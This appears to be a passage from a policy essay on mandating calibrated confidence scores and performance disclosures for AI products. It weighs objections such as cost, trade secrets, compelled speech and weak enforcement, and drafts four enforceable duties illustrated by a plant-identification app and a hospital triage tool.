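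The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. One page of the report, *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), argues that companies should be responsible for proving, throughout a system's life, that it performs as they claim. Another page, *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), calls for giving people the information they need to make sense of outputs, mainly that AI is in use and where content came from. That page mentions a confidence score only for software that detects watermarks.

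#### Few calls for both in marketing

Calls to include both probabilities and training data in product marketing are very hard to find, and none of the proposals below makes one. *AI Marketing Regulations*, a small petition from December 2025, asks Congress to ban advertisements that imply AI is conscious and to require disclaimers about machine output. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, includes a fair-marketing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Fair marketing and advertising practice requirement* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes another federal bill, intended to give the public more information about how companies make AI products. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) comes closest on training data. It recommends that reviewers independent of the designers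 check the data, and that developers prominently disclose to users any defects they can't fix.

One reason for the scarcity may be that each probability belongs to a single output, which doesn't exist yet when a customer sees the advertisement. An advertiser can state at most whether the product provides probabilities and how well they matched test results.

### Knowing when to overrule a system

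Hendrycks and colleagues made the AI safety argument for calibrated confidence in 2021, saying that it helps people who oversee a system decide when to override it. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its supervisor has time to check 100. The agent reports 99% confidence in 900 of the actions and 70% in the other 100. If those figures are calibrated, about nine of the 900 actions and 30 of the 100 are mistakes. By checking the 100 low-confidence actions, the supervisor would find about 30 of the 39 mistakes. If the agent reported 99% for every action, the supervisor would have to choose 100 at random and would find about four.

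*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) applies the case for compulsory disclosure to AI that prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval. Its first requirement is a calibrated confidence threshold below which the system must abstain and pass the case to a clinician. If a patient came to harm, investigators could also use the recorded score to see whether the system had acted on low confidence, which bears on who is liable.

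*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would likewise require researchers to report uncertainty in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Where there is little experimental evidence, research teams would ask experts for probabilities. They would also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to the estimates of those who did well.

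The argument depends on scores falling when the system is given inputs it handles poorly. The satellite models described earlier kept giving high scores under heavy cloud, so a supervisor who checked only their low-scoring answers would have missed many errors. Even where the scores are reliable, the argument establishes only that the supervisor needs them, not that the public does.

### The case for a mandate

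Buyers usually can't see how reliable a system is. In *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was trained on. The same holds for confidence scores. Suppose two companies sell equally accurate software to hospitals, and for the same patients one reports an honest 75% confidence and the other an inflated 95%. A hospital that sees only a demonstration may well choose the second, and the first company will then have lost the sale despite spending money on calibration.

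Some sellers overstate what their products can do. Law360 counted at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over allegedly deceptive claims about AI and other automated tools. The count doesn't show how common the practice is, because the agency chooses which cases to bring. The existing rule on evidence also leaves a company free to say nothing about accuracy. If buyers treated silence as a bad sign, companies with good results would publish them without a mandate. But the review of nine leading model families found no calibration figures for any of them, which suggests that buyers don't yet put much pressure on developers.

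A published probability can also be checked. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a medical system that always gives a confident answer is in a sense "unfalsifiable from the outside". This is slightly overstated, because a hospital can still count the system's wrong answers. But without stated probabilities, the hospital has no expected number of errors to compare with that count. If a system gives its answer for each of 100 patients a 90% probability of being right, and only 75 are right, chance is a very unlikely explanation and the hospital has grounds for a complaint.

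To show what secrecy can hide, Garrett and Rudin cite the FBI's statistics for DNA matches, which contained simple mathematical errors that affected calculations for more than 15 years. Lawyers and researchers couldn't find the errors because the FBI hadn't published the figures.

### Objections and replies

#### Users misread the numbers

Some chatbot users thought a high percentage meant the system had already checked its answer, and people in several experiments did not make better decisions when shown accurate scores. Experts can have trouble too. Bhatt and colleagues imagine software that estimates a patient's breast cancer stage and gives a 95% range. For many healthy patients the range would include early-stage cancer, so doctors might decide the software was too vague to be useful and always override it.

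This is a good argument against prescribing one display for every product. It is much weaker against requiring companies to test their scores and file the results, because the regulator's staff can learn to read a calibration table. A rule could also require companies to test the display on users. Gerke points out that the FDA did this for Apple's heart-monitoring app, whose users had to show they could operate it correctly after reading only the labelling.

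#### One rule can't suit every system

A percentage works better for a species name than for a page of legal advice containing 20 claims, and the stakes also differ. NTIA considers it impractical to require certification for all AI systems, and notes the concern that compulsory certification before release would favour established companies.

Legislators can meet many of these objections by limiting the disclosure duty to systems that choose among defined answers or predict a defined event, and by asking for more evidence where mistakes do more harm. These limits don't settle what to require of chatbots. A regulator could require calibration results on a set of questions with short answers, but good results wouldn't show that a chatbot's longer answers were reliable.

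#### Firms can pass with useless scores

A product can pass a calibration test even if its scores don't distinguish one case from another, as with the app that always printed 72.5%. A mandate that set only a maximum calibration error would reward such products.

The remedy is to require a second figure that shows how much the scores improve on the average. For an event that happens to a share π of cases, one such figure is

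$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 10% of emergency patients will need intensive care. A tool that gives every patient a 10% chance of needing it has a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill of zero. A second tool gives a fifth of the patients a 40% chance and the rest 2.5%. If it is calibrated, its Brier score is 0.0675 and its skill is 0.25. Both tools pass the calibration test, but only the second helps a nurse decide whom to see first. US weather stations made the same kind of comparison for their rain forecasts in the 1960s.

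Any minimum skill score would be arbitrary, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Publishing the scores would at least let hospitals compare tools that the companies had tested on the same patients.

#### Disclosure costs money

Estimating uncertainty can take much more computation. Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much as training one, and Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova point out that this can have legal consequences in the EU. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts there as posing systemic risk and comes under stricter rules. A single model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations falls below the limit, but an ensemble of five needs 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a developer could face stricter regulation for measuring uncertainty more carefully.

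The paper raises the question of whether regulators should exclude computation used to produce confidence scores from the count, which seems sensible. The problem also affects fewer methods than it might appear to. The limit counts only computation for training, so asking a finished model the same question ten times adds nothing to the total, and temperature scaling takes almost no computation.

The labelled test cases are probably the larger expense for a small developer. If an expert charges $20 to identify a specimen, a test on 1,000 specimens costs $20,000, and the developer may need to repeat it after every major update. A company with millions of subscribers can easily afford that, but a volunteer project can't. A regulator could pay for one shared test set, which would also make developers' results comparable.

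#### Disclosure exposes trade secrets

A table showing that 83% of answers given at 90% confidence were right reveals very little about how a model works. Detailed scores for every possible class reveal more, and a competitor can use them to train a copy of the model, but the developer can reduce this risk by rounding the scores or showing only the top few.

Training data are a harder case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the aims of disclosure laws with what those laws make companies disclose. An auditor who wants to know whether training data represent a particular population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, not just a summary. The disclosures that best protect secrets are therefore often too vague for this purpose.

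One way around this is to disclose the secret to only a few people. Garrett and Rudin describe DNA software whose code New York City's medical examiner had kept secret. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, experts found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the software. In New Jersey, a court gave a defendant access to a company's code under a protective order, which limits what recipients may do with the code.

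Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a different solution for medical images, called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before using an AI device on a patient, the hospital would upload the patient's scan to a secure service run by the manufacturer or another company, which would compare it with the images used to train and test the device. If the scan was an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, seek a second check, or trust its answer less. Nobody outside the service would see the training images. The scheme would be voluntary, and hospitals wouldn't have to hire consultants to judge the data.

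Unlike a demographic summary, the comparison concerns the individual patient. It could catch a scan from an unusual machine even if the training data covered the patient's demographic group well. But Paragon presents the method as a hypothesis, and someone would have to test how dissimilar a scan must be before the device becomes unreliable. The comparison would use general visual features instead of those the device has learned, so it might flag harmless differences in contrast and miss a small difference that matters. An "outlier" warning also isn't a probability, and the device can still get a familiar-looking scan wrong. The method would be a useful addition to calibration evidence, but buyers couldn't use it to compare two devices.

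#### Compelled statements raise free-speech questions

Requiring a company to publish a confidence score compels it to speak, and xAI has challenged California's training-data law partly on the ground that it compels speech. US courts generally give governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commerce than to compel opinions. "Right on 830 of 1,000 test photos" is a fact about a test, while "There is a 90% chance that this is a chanterelle" is closer to a judgement, and a developer might say that it doesn't believe it. Legislators could lower the legal risk by requiring a statement about past results on similar cases, which is also the wording that users are least likely to misunderstand.

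#### Nobody reads mandated disclosures

Plenty of evidence from outside AI supports this objection. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the large volume of mandated information neither understandable nor useful, and Fung and colleagues, whose study of 18 disclosure policies found that such policies are often ineffective. ONC made a similar argument when it repealed the American rule on model cards in health-record software.

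A second problem is that the labels may be wrong, as food labels have often been. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48% of product labels misstated vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Proposals for AI "nutrition labels" tend to assume that food labels work better than this.

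California's training-data law has the same weakness. According to Shen and colleagues, it names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Fines under the EU's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that trained on copyrighted books might sensibly risk the Californian penalty, since an honest disclosure could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more.

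Mandatory disclosure can work even if few people read the figures, as long as the right people do. One hospital purchasing committee that rejects a bad product protects thousands of patients who never see the figures. However, a mandate can't work without inspectors, because the companies with the worst results have the most to gain from misreporting them. Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money to do the work, and setting penalties in proportion to the violation.

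### Four draft duties

Most of these proposals are too general for an inspector to enforce. The four duties below are more specific. The test cases are a free app that names wild plants, and a hospital triage tool that estimates each emergency patient's chance of needing intensive care within 24 hours.

#### A number on each output

*With each output, the supplier must show the probability that it is correct, or that the predicted event will happen, and state in plain words what the probability refers to.*

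To test the plant app, an inspector would photograph plants that botanists had identified, keep the photos unpublished, and run them through the app on an ordinary phone. The inspector would check that the probability appeared on the same screen as the plant's name, then count how often answers with each probability were right.

A company could evade a disclosure rule by reporting its confidence in a broader category than the name it displays. Wild carrot and deadly hemlock belong to the same family, so a plant-identification app that displayed "Wild carrot" above "95% sure of the family" could be perfectly calibrated and still get someone killed. The rule should therefore require the probability that the most specific name on the screen is correct. A company that was confident only of the family would then have to drop the species name or show a low probability beside it.

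The triage tool is harder to check because hospitals act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly gives 200 patients a 40% risk, so that 80 of them would need intensive care under ordinary treatment. Nurses see the warning and act early, and 30 of the 80 recover without intensive care. Only the other 50, or 25% of the 200, end up there, and the tool looks badly overconfident. A company with a tool that really was overconfident could offer the same explanation. The inspector can't tell the two cases apart without results from a period when the tool ran but staff couldn't see its scores.

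#### Declared performance

*Before sale and after each major update, the supplier must publish the system's error rates at its default settings, on a kind of test that the regulator specifies, with the number of cases and the results for each specified group.*

A plant-identification app's measured accuracy depends heavily on which plants are in the test. If the app is right on 95% of garden flowers and 40% of grasses, it scores 89.5% on a test with nine flowers for every grass and 67.5% on an even mix. If the regulator specifies the mix, the company can't choose the one that gives the higher score. The company would then train on the test photos, so the inspector needs new photos each year and should compare the results with the declared figures.

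For the triage tool, the inspector would want to know what share of seriously ill patients it flags and what share of other patients it wrongly flags, both at the same threshold. A company could test the tool at ten hospitals and publish only the best result. If the tool catches 85% of seriously ill patients everywhere, and each hospital has 100 such patients, the best result will typically be about 90% by luck alone. Gerke's label would prevent this selective reporting by listing every site. The inspector would also need the company to register its tests in advance, because otherwise a site with poor results might never appear in the records.

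#### Calibration evidence filed with a regulator

*The supplier must file the score, outcome and group for every case in a calibration test. The duty covers any score that the system displays or uses to decide what to display.*

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) gives a good standard for the evidence, although it concerns accountants. Under that standard, no one could call a score calibrated without an independently evaluated target, held-out cases, a stated calibration procedure and an estimate of the calibration result's uncertainty. Neither a language model's stated confidence nor its token probabilities would count.

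With a file of individual cases, the inspector can choose the groupings and recalculate the results. Suppose the triage tool gave 400 patients a 5% risk and 36 of them, or 9%, needed intensive care. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 12%, so the tool is understating the risk for patients whom staff are likely to leave waiting. A company might try to avoid the duty by showing only green, amber and red instead of percentages. The second sentence of the duty would still apply, because the scores decide the colours.

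The plant app's company could discard blurred photos as "invalid" before filing. The inspector should compare the number of photos the company collected with the number it filed, and ask to see the discarded ones. But for a free hobby app, the burden of this duty probably outweighs its benefit, unless the app tells people which plants they can eat.

Some companies might prefer to file results for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) recommends conformal prediction, a method that produces such sets, as a way to show regulators that a system's uncertainty measures are reliable. An inspector would then have to check how long the lists were as well as how often they contained the right answer, because a plant app that listed every species it knew would almost always include the right one.

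#### An advertising rule

*An advertisement that states or implies how well a system works must give the metric, the test conditions and both kinds of error at one setting, and link to a description of the training data. Its figures must match the supplier's filings.*

The last sentence makes the rule easier to enforce. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that companies now produce many compulsory AI disclosures alongside their marketing, and that they risk liability under two sets of laws when the disclosures and the marketing don't match. An inspector could start from such a mismatch without first testing the product.

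If the plant app's advertisement said "Identifies any plant", the inspector would compare that claim with the list of species in the training data. The company could most easily avoid this check by changing the claim to something like "Your pocket botanist", which probably counts as puffery. To prevent this, legislators could require every plant-identification app to state its accuracy in a fixed place in the app store, whatever the advertisement says. That would turn an advertising rule into a general duty to declare performance, and it would bring the same testing costs for small developers.

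Hospitals rarely buy triage software because of a public advertisement. Law360 notes that all four of the recent FTC cases it examined involved products sold to businesses, so the rule would have to cover sales presentations, tender documents and emails. An inspector could ask several hospitals for the slides they were shown, but a salesperson can still make a claim aloud and leave no record. A hospital's best protection is a contract that states the figure and lets the hospital cancel if the tool doesn't reach it on the hospital's own patients.
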